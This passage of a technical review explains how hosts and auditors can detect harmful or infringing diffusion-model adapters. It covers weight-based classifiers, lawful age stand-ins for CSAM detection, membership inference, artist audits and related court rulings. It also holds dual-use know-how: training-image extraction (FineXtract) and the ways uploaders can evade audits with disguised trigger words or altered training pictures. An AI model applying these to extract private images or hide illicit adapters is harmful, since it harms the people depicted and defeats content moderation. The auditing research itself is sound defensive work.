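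The simplest network, which received the entries of A and B as one long list, was right only 72.4% of the time. Its score was the same in every repeat, so it was probably just giving the more common answer each time. It failed because there are many ways to store the same adapter. For any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

At rank 1, G is a single number. For example, it can double every entry of B and halve every entry of A, which changes the whole file but has no effect on the pictures. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B with one another. Two adapters that have the same effect can therefore have files with no obvious resemblance.

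One solution is to multiply B by A first, since the product is the same for every G. A network given the full products reached 89.1%, but the products are far larger than the factors. The best network, GL-net, first shrinks both factors in a way that keeps its answer independent of G, then multiplies them.

### Grouping adapters by artist

Liu and colleagues wanted to search collections of adapters by style. They chose 140 artists with at least 100 available works each and trained 30 adapters per artist for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained each adapter on 15 randomly chosen pictures, with a random trigger word and captions that almost never mentioned the artist. All the adapters had the same rank and training settings.

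Next, Liu and colleagues turned each adapter into a long list of numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of lists differs most. About 150 directions were enough. They then used a standard clustering program to sort the adapters into 140 groups without giving it the artists' identities. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for a perfect match with the artists and about 0% for random groups.

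The score depended heavily on the layers used. Feed-forward layers gave 96.5%, self-attention 94.8%, the whole network 90.2% and cross-attention only 67.3%. Liu and colleagues think cross-attention scored lowest because it mostly handles the meaning of the prompt, and their prompts contained random trigger words in place of style names.

For comparison, the best of six existing image-recognition methods scored 89.0% when grouping the training pictures themselves. Adapters for the same artist shared 37% of their training pictures on average, which makes grouping easier with either weights or pictures. In a separate search test with no shared pictures, the weights did about as well as image methods that had the original training pictures. The weights did better than image methods in nearly all the tests that used generated pictures, which are usually the only pictures a host has.

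These results probably depend on the uniform training settings. When Liu and colleagues trained test adapters on three pictures instead of 15, the adapters drifted away from their artist's group, and correcting for the drift required extra adapters with known labels. Liu and colleagues also used the raw entries of A and B, an approach that had failed for Putterman and colleagues. When Africa and colleagues later tried the same procedure on their own rank-16 adapters, whose other settings varied, it separated categories of content with an AUROC of only 0.673.

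### The direction an adapter adds

The method that Africa and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute avoids the storage problem and needs only simple classifiers. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits the product BA into a sum of simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1, and a strength σ, called the singular value. For an input x, the piece takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that amount of u to the layer's output. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and Africa and colleagues keep only u₁, the leading left singular vector, which is the direction of the adapter's strongest effect on the output.

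For a rank-1 example, let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (4, 3). Their product BA has the rows (12, 9) and (16, 12). The input (1, 0) adds (12, 16) to the output, and the input (0, 1) adds (9, 12). Both are multiples of (3, 4), as is the result for any other input. The length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). A also has length 5, so v₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and the strength is σ₁ = 5 × 5 = 25.

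Halving the adapter's strength changes the rows to (6, 4.5) and (8, 6) and lowers σ₁ to 12.5, but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). If the adapter instead responds to a different input, so that A is (0, 5), the rows become (0, 15) and (0, 20), and u₁ is again (0.6, 0.8). So u₁ depends only on what the adapter adds, not on how strongly it adds it or which input it responds to. Storing the original adapter as B = (6, 8) and A = (2, 1.5) doesn't change u₁ either, because the product is the same. The only remaining ambiguity is the sign, since reversing both u₁ and v₁ gives the same matrix, so the software has to choose signs consistently.

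An adapter of rank 16 has up to sixteen pieces in each matrix, and u₁ is informative only if the subject dominates. Suppose the subject contributes a single piece of strength 25, and the largest singular value of the rest is 5. A standard theorem limits the sine of the angle between u₁ and the subject's direction to 5 / (25 − 5) = 0.25, so the angle is at most about 14 degrees. If the largest singular value of the rest were 20, the formula would give 4, which doesn't limit the angle because a sine is never greater than 1.

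The way training starts also gives a reason to prefer the output direction to the input direction. B starts at zero and A at random values A₀. If fitting the training pictures requires adding a direction w whenever an input pattern a appears, the first training step makes BA proportional to w(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ. This leaves the output direction w intact, but the random matrix A₀ distorts the input pattern a. The argument covers only the first step, but the experiments are consistent with it. On the seven categories of harmless content in Africa and colleagues' benchmark, u₁ gave an AUROC of 0.979 and v₁ gave 0.822.

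For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method computes u₁ for each of the 16 matrices that produce the value vectors in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns to predict the label from this list.

None of this needs a graphics card. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, timed a shortcut similar to the one that Africa and colleagues use. The shortcut factors B and A separately, then decomposes only a small r × r matrix. This took 0.8 milliseconds per adapted matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product. All 16 matrices would take about 12 milliseconds, so a single machine could easily process every new upload to a large host.

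### How well it recognises content

The benchmark contains 957 adapters:

- 300 trained on faces grouped by apparent age;
- 300 on different genera of animals and plants;
- 100 each on birds, scenes and objects;
- 47 on textures;
- 10 on types of land cover.

Africa and colleagues randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser. The average AUROC for distinguishing one category from the rest was 0.976, with birds the hardest at 0.945. When the classifier had to choose a single category, its accuracy averaged about 76%. It mostly confused categories of detailed natural photographs, such as birds, scenes and genera.

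Africa and colleagues also compared several summaries of the same cross-attention weights:

| Summary of the weights | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading left singular vectors | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading left singular vector, u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per layer | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of the entries of BA | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Overall size of the change per layer | 16 | 0.850 |

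They conclude that direction identifies the subject and magnitude does not. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong. The singular values contain no directions, yet 128 of them score nearly as well as u₁. The categories must therefore differ in how strongly they change the network, even with randomised settings. This may be because some picture collections are more uniform than others, in which case part of every score in the table may reflect the collection and not its subject.

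In Putterman and colleagues' results, the network given only singular values predicted the number of training pictures better than any other, with 73.1% accuracy. But it was right about only 77.3% of the facial attributes, not much better than the network that had learned nothing. Strength seems to be more informative about the training set as a whole than about what a particular face looks like.

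Africa and colleagues tested whether u₁ reflects the subject of the images or the collection they came from. The birds in their benchmark come from two sources, a bird collection and a woodpecker genus in a collection of nature photographs. A detector trained on birds from both sources had an AUROC of 0.957. When they trained it on one source and tested it on the other, the AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction. The detector had clearly learned something about birds, because the nature collection also supplied many of the non-birds. But the drop is large enough that a host should expect results on real uploads to be closer to the lower figures.

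u₁ works surprisingly well in cross-attention, where Liu and colleagues got their worst results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues scored slightly higher with cross-attention (0.979) than with self-attention (0.937). Their focus on subjects rather than styles may partly explain the difference from Liu and colleagues. Another possible reason is that the raw weights include the input side, where a random trigger word has its effect, while u₁ excludes it. Consistent with this, replacing the captions with random ones did not reduce u₁'s accuracy.

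About a fifth of adapters alter no attention layers, so u₁ has to come from other layers. In a test with 120 adapters and four kinds of content, u₁ from the feed-forward and projection layers worked equally well, with an AUROC of 0.998. This is encouraging, but the test was small and easy, and it did not include adapters that change only the text encoder.

### Combining weights with activations

On the same benchmark, Gaussian probing did slightly better overall, with an AUROC of 0.986. It was better on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was better on age, genera, objects and land cover. The two methods make partly different mistakes, so combining them raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The gain was larger in the accuracy of naming the right category, which rose from 74% for u₁ and 82% for probing to about 90% for the two together.

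A host could compute u₁ for every upload, which takes almost no computing time, and probe only the adapters for which the result is unclear or worrying. This would save most of the computing time, but it would lose some of the benefit of probing, because an adapter confidently misclassified as harmless from u₁ would never be probed.

### Age as a lawful stand-in

Africa and colleagues developed u₁ to find CSAM adapters, but they trained and tested it only on harmless ones. They used the apparent age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in for the real target. On the 300 adapters trained on AI-generated faces, all from one collection, the classifier told adults, youths and children apart with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for probing.

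Developers use proxy concepts to test a base model, whereas this method trains a detector on harmless adapters and then uses it to examine the uploaded adapter itself. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much of what the detector learned carries over to uploaded adapters.

Africa and colleagues applied the age detector to 627 adapters of birds, scenes, textures and other unrelated content. The detector divides its confidence among adult, youth and child, so with no evidence it would give each one third. Its highest confidence for each adapter averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, the threshold for a confident label. Even with no errors in 627 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 0.5%, or nearly a thousand wrong flags on a host that receives 200,000 uploads a month. That is still a good result for a first check that takes so little compute.

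The detector also gave no confident label to any of 100 adapters that were trained on people but weren't part of the age experiment. Africa and colleagues take this as evidence that it responds to age rather than to faces in general. But people in photographs usually have a fairly obvious age, so a detector that could recognise age in any adapter should often have been confident about these. It may work only on adapters trained on the same image collection as the ones it learned from. Or each of the 100 adapters may have been trained on people of different ages, in which case low confidence would be correct. A test across two face collections, like the one with birds, would help settle this.

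In another experiment, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's confidence in "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces in the mixture (a rank correlation of 0.94) and passed one half when the share was about 55%. A host that wants to catch smaller shares needs a threshold below one half. Lowering it probably wouldn't flag many unrelated adapters, since most of those scored near one third.

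Experiments with a stand-in can show, without anyone handling illegal material, that the weights contain information about age and that a classifier can find it. They can't show that the classifier detects CSAM adapters, which involve both children and sexual content, because none of the adapters tested was sexual. Nobody knows how well u₁ distinguishes CSAM adapters from adult pornography adapters, which is the most important comparison. An age detector alone would also flag a harmless adapter that a parent makes from family photographs.

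A natural next step is to train a second detector on lawful adult adapters and flag uploads that score highly on both detectors, though this too would need testing. If an adapter has learned two things, the strongest direction, u₁, may represent only one of them, so using the three leading vectors might work better.

The classifier that Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on compressed weights did much worse on real CSAM adapters than in the laboratory, so good laboratory results may not carry over to real adapters. The u₁ method uses different features and might do better. Organisations that lawfully hold such adapters could easily test this, because the method needs no graphics cards or images, and they could report the scores without sharing the files.

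Stand-ins also work only if the host chooses the attribute in advance. Africa and colleagues tried instead to flag adapters that looked unusual compared with the rest. This worked well for textures (0.96) but was no better than chance for faces grouped by age (0.49).

### Finer attributes

Han and colleagues tested how much detail a more powerful method can extract from an adapter's weights. Their system decomposes each matrix as above and passes all the pieces, with their input directions, output directions and strengths, to a transformer. For one test they trained 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on a different celebrity, and predicted 40 facial attributes. Because no celebrity was repeated, the system could not succeed by recognising people from its training set.

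The average AUROC was 0.896, nearly the same as GL-net's 0.895, while networks that used the raw factors scored between 0.49 and 0.61. The system was much weaker on rare attributes. Its F1 score was 75% over all predictions pooled, but only 50% when every attribute counted equally.

In a harder test with 312 bird traits, the AUROC fell to 0.737. Finer detail seems harder to recover, although each bird adapter was trained on a single photograph, so there was also less to recover.

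A classifier can detect an attribute by relying on something merely correlated with it. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to edit adapters in *Adapters as Data*, but their method also provides a useful check for this problem. They used adapters of AI-generated people, all for one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and compressed each into a shorter code. For each attribute, they fitted the direction in the space of codes that best separated adapters with the attribute from those without it. They then moved an adapter along that direction and generated pictures from it.

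Moving an adapter's weights along the direction for baldness made a person's hair recede and then disappear, while the rest of the face stayed much the same. Because the direction changes what the model draws, it isn't just a quirk of the training settings. The same procedure worked on the uncompressed weights, so a detector doesn't need the compression step. The directions for sex and eyeglasses were also clear, but the one for an oval face had hardly any visible effect and was the worst at picking out the right adapters. An auditor could test her own detector by checking whether moving along its direction changes the images as expected, at least for lawful content.

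The scores that Grävinghoff and colleagues report for these directions are somewhat too high, because different adapters of the same person could appear in both the training and the test set. The 64,974 adapters in the original collection depict only 9,256 people.

### Why each base model needs its own detector

The length of the u₁ list depends on the base model's layers. It has 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83,200 for SDXL and 58,368 for the FLUX version that Africa and colleagues used. Lists of equal length would still be hard to compare, because the numbers have no fixed meaning across separately trained networks. The hundredth channel of a layer might respond to skin texture in one network and to straight edges in another.

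Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained adapters for 12 of their artists on SDXL. The adapters again formed groups by artist, but the arrangement of the groups only weakly resembled the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A detector trained on adapters for one model can also work on adapters for a closely related model. Han and colleagues trained theirs on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied it unchanged to adapters for version 1.5. Its AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.893 for a detector trained on adapters for version 1.5. Many people make adapters for altered versions of SDXL and FLUX, and a host would have to check whether the original detector still works for each popular version.

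The method carries over between base models. Africa and colleagues trained separate age detectors for SDXL and FLUX, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978. When a company releases a new base model, a safety team can start training harmless stand-in adapters on the first day, without waiting for known CSAM adapters.

In the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, three adapters per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 gave about 0.97. Using 80 for each of three age groups would require 240 adapters. Liu and colleagues took about 10 minutes to train one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and estimated five hours for FLUX, so training all 240 would take roughly 40 hours of computing for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,200 for FLUX, and a company could afford either.

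### Why one person is harder than a category

All these detectors recognise kinds of content, but a woman who complains to a host wants to know whether an adapter depicts her specifically. A list of attributes is a poor way to find out. Five yes-or-no attributes, covering features such as hair, age and glasses, divide everyone into at most 32 groups, so even a perfect description of her would fit many other people. If each prediction is right 91.3% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 63% of the time.

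The differences between people are also smaller than the differences between categories. Adapters trained on images of two young women with similar hair learn mostly the same things, and only a small part of the weight change distinguishes them. Similarly, the groups for some painters and their pupils overlapped.

Some evidence suggests that an adapter's weights contain information about whom it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained 20 adapters for each of seven people, after removing gendered words from the captions, and the adapters formed seven well-separated groups. But a host would have to tell thousands of people apart, including many it has no examples of, using adapters with all kinds of settings.

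The host could still use the weights to search for one person. As with Gaussian probing, it would train some adapters on her photographs with her consent. It would then look for uploads whose weights are unusually close to those of these adapters, much as Liu and colleagues searched for artists. It would check the closest matches by comparing faces in generated portraits. The search would need a separate set of adapters for each base model, and it would produce more false positives as the host added people to its list.

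*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) describes a method that avoids training a detector for every concept. The method maps a model's weights into the same space as a text encoder's vectors, so an auditor can compare the model with any phrase. It correctly labelled some models from object categories missing from the training set. It should work for "teapot" and perhaps for a famous actor, but a text encoder has learned nothing useful about the name of a private person.

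Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, need neither a list of concepts nor reference pictures. They use the right singular vectors, the input side that Africa and colleagues discard. The size of an adapter's effect on an input x is given by

‖BAx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · x)² + σ₂²(v₂ · x)² + …

In the two-by-two example, the input (0.8, 0.6) lies along v₁ and produces a change of length 25, while (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to v₁ and produces no change. The adapter therefore responds most strongly to prompts whose vectors lie along the leading input directions. Because the input side varies with the trigger word, it is a poor guide to the subject but the right place to look for a trigger.

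In the method's first stage, a search program proposes many prompts, keeps those that align best with the leading input directions, and varies them to find better ones. The program computes the alignment from the text and the weights, so it doesn't need to generate pictures. The second stage generates pictures from a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter. It selects the prompt whose pictures with the adapter are consistent with one another and clearly different from the base model's.

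This could help the student whose classmate trained an adapter on her, although someone would still have to identify the face. Qiu and colleagues assume that the main subject of training leaves the strongest trace, so the search could miss a subject that made up only a small part of the training pictures. Because the second stage generates pictures, a host can't use the full method when the hidden concept may be CSAM.

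## Testing whether particular images or an artist's work were used

An audit can show that an adapter draws a certain woman or imitates a certain illustrator, but it may not show whose pictures the adapter was trained on. Their source matters for copyright, which protects particular works, and in cases where possessing the pictures was itself a crime.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given image was in a model's training set. The simplest method uses the model's denoising error on the image. Training directly reduces this error on the training images, so it should be lower for them than for similar images not used in training.

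Suppose the teapot's owner took a twenty-first photograph and left it out of the training set. Loading her adapter might reduce the error by 1% on a photograph of a dog, 30% on the unused teapot photograph and 40% on the twenty she used. The gap between 1% and 30% shows that the adapter has learned the teapot. Only the smaller gap between 30% and 40% is evidence that she used those particular photographs. That gap comes from details the adapter memorised, such as the crumbs on the kitchen table.

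*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) was the first study of how to detect whether an image was used to train a diffusion model. It tested four models on faces and medical images. The denoising error was most informative at steps with little added noise, presumably because the broad shapes were still visible and the model had to estimate only fine detail. At best, the test found every training image with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It became less accurate as the training set grew, which should help audits of adapters, since many are trained on only a few dozen pictures.

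A host can run this test because it has the weights, but an artist who finds a suspicious model behind a commercial website can only send it prompts and look at the results. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2025) presents a test for that situation, based on similarity scores. The auditor first trains her own models, called shadow models, on pictures she knows, to learn which scores to expect. Pang and Wang tried the test on models from Civitai, found a clear difference between the scores of training images and other images, and proposed the test as an auditing tool for artists.

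### A test on staff photographs

Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, also assumed that the auditor can only send prompts. They collected staff portraits from the websites of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and Aalborg University. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,120 portraits from DTU and another on 1,120 from Aalborg, and kept the rest for testing.

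To audit the DTU model, Holme and colleagues generated 2,500 portraits with it and 2,500 with the Aalborg model. They trained an image classifier to tell the two sets apart, then used it to score real photographs. If the DTU model's output resembles its training pictures, those pictures should score high. The comparison set has to be AI-generated too, because otherwise the classifier may just learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. When they used real Aalborg portraits for comparison in one of the tests, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.71.

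They also scored the photographs with CLIP, without using the fine-tuned model. These scores measure how easily the photographs can be told apart by appearance alone.

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Photographs not used | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Aalborg | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| DTU, mixed half and half with other faces | Aalborg | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| DTU | A public collection of faces | 0.89 | 0.99 |
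| DTU with a visible watermark | Aalborg | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DTU with a nearly invisible watermark | Aalborg | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DTU | Other DTU portraits | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The last row is the most important because the classifier could hardly distinguish the DTU portraits that the model had trained on from those it had not. Holme and colleagues conclude that their method works for a dataset as a whole but not for single images. Even the claim about whole datasets is generous, because the unused DTU portraits are also a dataset, and the classifier would presumably have flagged them almost as often. It recognises the look of a DTU staff portrait. Averaging the scores over hundreds of portraits would make the verdict more certain, even when it wrongly identified the unused portraits as training data.

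Part of the 0.86 AUROC also comes from the comparison set. When Holme and colleagues replaced the DTU model's output with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion, which was probably not trained on these portraits, the AUROC was still 0.66. The classifier had learned to recognise Aalborg's portraits and classified everything else as DTU's.

Within these limits, the method was fairly robust. It worked after 50 passes through the training pictures, the fewest tested, and a general prompt, "a profile picture", did about as well as "a dtu headshot". The guidance scale mattered more, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89 at scales from 4 to 12 but only 0.58 at 16, where the faces became distorted.

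A woman who asks about her Instagram photographs could improve the comparison by giving the host ten photographs she has published and ten similar ones she has never shared. The host would measure how much the adapter reduces the denoising error on each. The probability that the reduction would by chance be larger on every published photograph than on any private one is 1 in 184,756. The two sets have to be alike in every other way, so she could not compare holiday pictures with passport photographs. An artist with unpublished work could use the same design. Nobody seems to have tested it on uploaded adapters.

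*Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes tests for whether the training data included any photographs of a particular person. For an adapter made to depict one person, this is nearly the same as a concept audit. Most complainants probably care about this too, since a fake nude is just as harmful whichever photographs the uploader used.

### Recovering the training pictures

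Recovering a picture from the model would be the most convincing evidence that the picture was used. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) introduces FineXtract, a method for doing this that compares the fine-tuned model with its base.

They assume that fine-tuning moves a model part of the way from what it drew before towards the new training pictures. If p is the probability that the base model gives to an image, q the probability under the training pictures alone, and p′ the probability that the fine-tuned model gives, then

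p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the length of training. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average, and a diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability. The fine-tuned model's noise estimate is therefore a weighted average too:

ε̂(fine-tuned) = (1 − λ) · ε̂(base) + λ · ε̂(training pictures)

An auditor can compute the first two estimates and solve for the third:

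ε̂(training pictures) = ε̂(fine-tuned) + (w − 1) · (ε̂(fine-tuned) − ε̂(base)), with w = 1/λ

If λ is one third, then w is 3. If the base model estimates 0.2 and the fine-tuned model estimates 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. This exaggerates what fine-tuning changed, much as ordinary guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. In practice the auditor doesn't know λ, so she has to find a value of w that works. When she has the training captions, she runs the fine-tuned model with a caption and the base model without one.

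FineXtract then generates 50 pictures for every training picture and looks for groups of pictures that closely resemble one another, since a memorised picture should appear repeatedly. It raises the similarity threshold until the number of groups equals the number of training pictures, which the auditor has to know or guess. It keeps the most typical picture from each group.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on ten models from Hugging Face whose training pictures were public. They counted a training picture as recovered if its similarity to an extracted picture exceeded 0.7 (strict) or 0.6 (loose) on a scale designed to detect copies.

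| Models | Most weights fine-tuned: strict / loose | Adapters: strict / loose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 artists, 10 pictures each | 6% / 22% | 1% / 5% |
| 30 objects, 4–6 photographs each | 25% / 45% | 4% / 18% |
| Models from Hugging Face | 13% / 38% | 2% / 11% |

Their abstract reports about 20% in most cases, which is closer to the results for models with most of their weights fine-tuned than to those for adapters. At the strict rate of 2%, an auditor would expect to recover less than one of the twenty teapot photographs. Recovery also became harder with more training pictures. With twenty pictures, the auditor has to generate a thousand images, which would take about an hour on Wu and colleagues' hardware.

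A recovered picture is strong evidence when it matches a photograph the complainant already holds, provided the base model can't produce the same picture on its own. Failure to recover a picture is little evidence that it wasn't used. The uploader can also make recovery harder by randomly altering the training pictures. One such technique reduced the loose recovery rate from 35% to 3%, but it left the model's output largely unusable.

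FineXtract assumes that the auditor has the training captions, which hosts often lack. Wu and colleagues could partly recover them from the first layer that fine-tuning changes. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 prompt search, which also compares an adapter with its base model, might supply better captions, though they did not test it for this purpose.

### Auditing for an artist's work

Artists often suspect that someone has trained a model on their work in general, rather than on a single picture, because the model imitates their style. *ArtistAuditor* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. Their earlier workshop paper, *WIP* (2024), explains the approach in detail and describes a forerunner called StyleAuditor.

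The auditor needs around twenty works by the artist, works by other artists, and the ability to send prompts to the suspect model. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of features taken from four of its layers. The early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and the later ones to shapes and objects. A second network f, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for the artist's works and −1 for other artists' works.

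Generated pictures differ slightly from paintings whatever their style, and this could mislead the discriminator. The auditor therefore has the suspect model imitate famous paintings and adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = (y − f(x))² + (f(x_generated) − f(x_original))²

Here y is the correct label of picture x. The second term penalises the discriminator for scoring an imitation differently from its original, so it learns to ignore the traces that the generator leaves.

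To run the audit, the auditor uses captioning software to describe each of the artist's works and adds the artist's name to each description. The suspect model generates pictures from these prompts, and the discriminator scores them. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the model was fine-tuned on the artist's work.

The 2024 version had an accuracy of over 90% and a false positive rate below 1.3%. Du and colleagues collected 600 works by thirty artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on half of them and used the other half as negative cases. One false accusation among thirty artists would be more than 3% of the total, so the false positive rate is presumably calculated over repeated runs or single pictures. ArtistAuditor did similarly well on a wider range of tests, with an AUROC above 0.937 on six combinations of models and datasets. Du and colleagues also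 tried it on Scenario, a commercial image-generation platform.

Because the prompts contain the artist's name, the test could flag a fine-tuned model whose base model was already trained on a famous artist's work. Du and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by collecting works that were unlikely to be in Stable Diffusion's training data. For better-known artists, the auditor should run the same prompts on the base model.

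### Why style is a hard target

Style has no precise definition. Du and colleagues describe it as a mixture of brushwork, colour, composition and subject matter, among other things, and point out that Monet and Degas were both impressionists but painted very differently. Image-recognition networks also tend to fail to separate how an artist paints from what the artist paints. According to *StyleDecoupler* (2026), this is why current models do well on styles in their training data but generalise poorly to the rest of the world's art. So if a painter mostly painted harbours, a detector may flag any model that draws harbours well.

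Some artists may not have a style distinctive enough to detect. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements In the Era Of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) count an artist's style as unique if a classifier can consistently recognise the artist's works as their own. Their tool compares an artist with 372 others and then checks whether the same style appears in generated pictures. When they prompted three popular models, only 20% of the prolific artists they studied seemed at risk of having their style copied. Fine-tuning would presumably raise that figure, since it is used to teach a model what it draws badly. An auditor could still use the first half of the procedure to test whether a classifier can tell an illustrator's real drawings from those of her colleagues. If it can't, a style audit of a model can't distinguish her style either.

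Artists are harder to identify when their styles are mixed. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) provides a benchmark of 1.95 million generated images for testing whether a method can tell, from the image alone, which of 110 artists the prompt named. Every kind of method had the most difficulty with prompts that named several artists. An uploader who trains a model on the work of five illustrators may produce a similar blend.

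Even perfect recognition of an artist's style would not prove that a model was trained on her work. A model can learn an illustrator's style from her pupils, her imitators or another model's output, without training on any of her pictures. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of adapter weights, the groups for some painters also overlapped with those for their pupils. A positive result from ArtistAuditor is therefore good evidence that the model imitates the artist, but weaker evidence that the uploader used her work. Testing ArtistAuditor on hard negatives, such as models trained only on imitations, would show how much weaker that evidence is.

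A signature or visible watermark can give more direct evidence. If the model's pictures contain a garbled version of the illustrator's signature, somebody probably trained it on pictures with that signature. In the experiment on staff portraits, the visible watermark made the test nearly perfect, while the hidden one made no difference.

### What copyright protects

Copyright does not protect style itself, although Moayeri and colleagues argue that generative models make it urgent to reconsider this. An illustrator can object when someone copies her drawing of a fox, but not when someone draws a new fox in her style. A copyright claim therefore needs evidence about particular works, though a style audit can support a complaint under a host's rules. Someone who appears in a photograph may be unable to make a copyright claim, because the copyright usually belongs to the photographer.

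If an uploader used protected works, the host will want to know whether the model itself counts as a copy, because the host distributes it. Two courts reached different results on this question in November 2025.

**Getty Images v Stability AI.** Getty, a photo agency, sued in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, it dropped its claim about the training, admitting there was no evidence that this took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). The remaining copyright claim concerned the import and distribution of the finished model. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that a model can be an "article" of the kind the law covers, but that Stable Diffusion contained no infringing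 copies. Getty won only on a few trade mark points, over generated pictures that reproduced its watermarks.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty says the term does not require anyone to have made an actual copy. The case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

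**GEMA v OpenAI.** GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that on 11 November the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing training data but not these reproductions. In Taylor Wessing's translation (2025), the court said the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", and that it did not matter how the memorisation worked.

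OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the law firm MME (2026) expects the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2026 the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). That judgment was not final either.

The two November rulings concerned different facts, which makes them easier to reconcile. The Munich court had evidence that the model produced particular lyrics without deceptive prompting. The London court found no copies of Getty's photographs in a model trained on an enormous collection. An adapter is a small file trained on perhaps twenty pictures, a hundred times each, so it is much more likely than a model like that to have memorised one. If an ordinary prompt makes the adapter reproduce an illustrator's drawing, the Munich reasoning suggests that the file contains a copy, and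 the London ruling doesn't clearly exclude this.

A picture that only FineXtract can recover is a harder case. The host could argue that no ordinary user would ever see it, but that may not be enough if the Munich court's view that it doesn't matter how a work is stored survives the appeals.

### When nobody may look at the pictures

Most of these methods can't be used for CSAM. FineXtract and the prompting-based tests generate pictures, and every form of membership inference needs the suspected training images. A reporting hotline that lawfully holds known images could in principle measure denoising errors on them, since that doesn't involve generating anything new from a prompt. The hotline would still need legal advice, because a noise estimate can be converted into an approximate picture. The test would also reveal little about training images the hotline had never seen.

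In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (February 2026), Budd, Joshi and colleagues try to detect illegal training images without these steps, because the auditor must not generate images from a suspicious model and the uploader may have disguised the prompts that trigger it. Their framework combines four kinds of evidence, which they call embedding analysis, trajectory classification, parameter inspection (examining the weights) and neural network encoding. Trajectory classification presumably means classifying the path that a latent takes during denoising, which would make it related to Gaussian probing.

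Combining methods is sensible, since Africa and colleagues found that tests based on weights and tests based on activations make partly different mistakes. But Budd and colleagues describe the framework as promising and leave controlled experiments to future work, so it has no error rates yet. Such experiments could begin with adapters trained on harmless pictures, with some of the trigger words disguised. They would need to show that the four kinds of evidence together outperform the best single kind, and that the result depends on the subject of the training pictures rather than the collection they came from.

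## Hidden, mixed and combined concepts

Most of the tests described so far used adapters that had learned one subject, which nobody had tried to hide. Real uploads are often messier. An adapter may have a trigger word unrelated to its subject, it may have learned several subjects, or someone may have altered its weights. Even an adapter that passes every check can produce unwanted pictures once a user combines it with another adapter or with the abilities of its base model.

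### Misleading trigger words

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned 60 models, 50 on celebrities and 10 on cartoon characters, with trigger words unrelated to the subject, as if the teapot's owner had written "umbrella" in her captions instead of "TOK teapot". They audited these models with their image-free method, which compares a model's denoising errors on reference pictures with those of its base model. They designed the method to depend as little as possible on the prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger.

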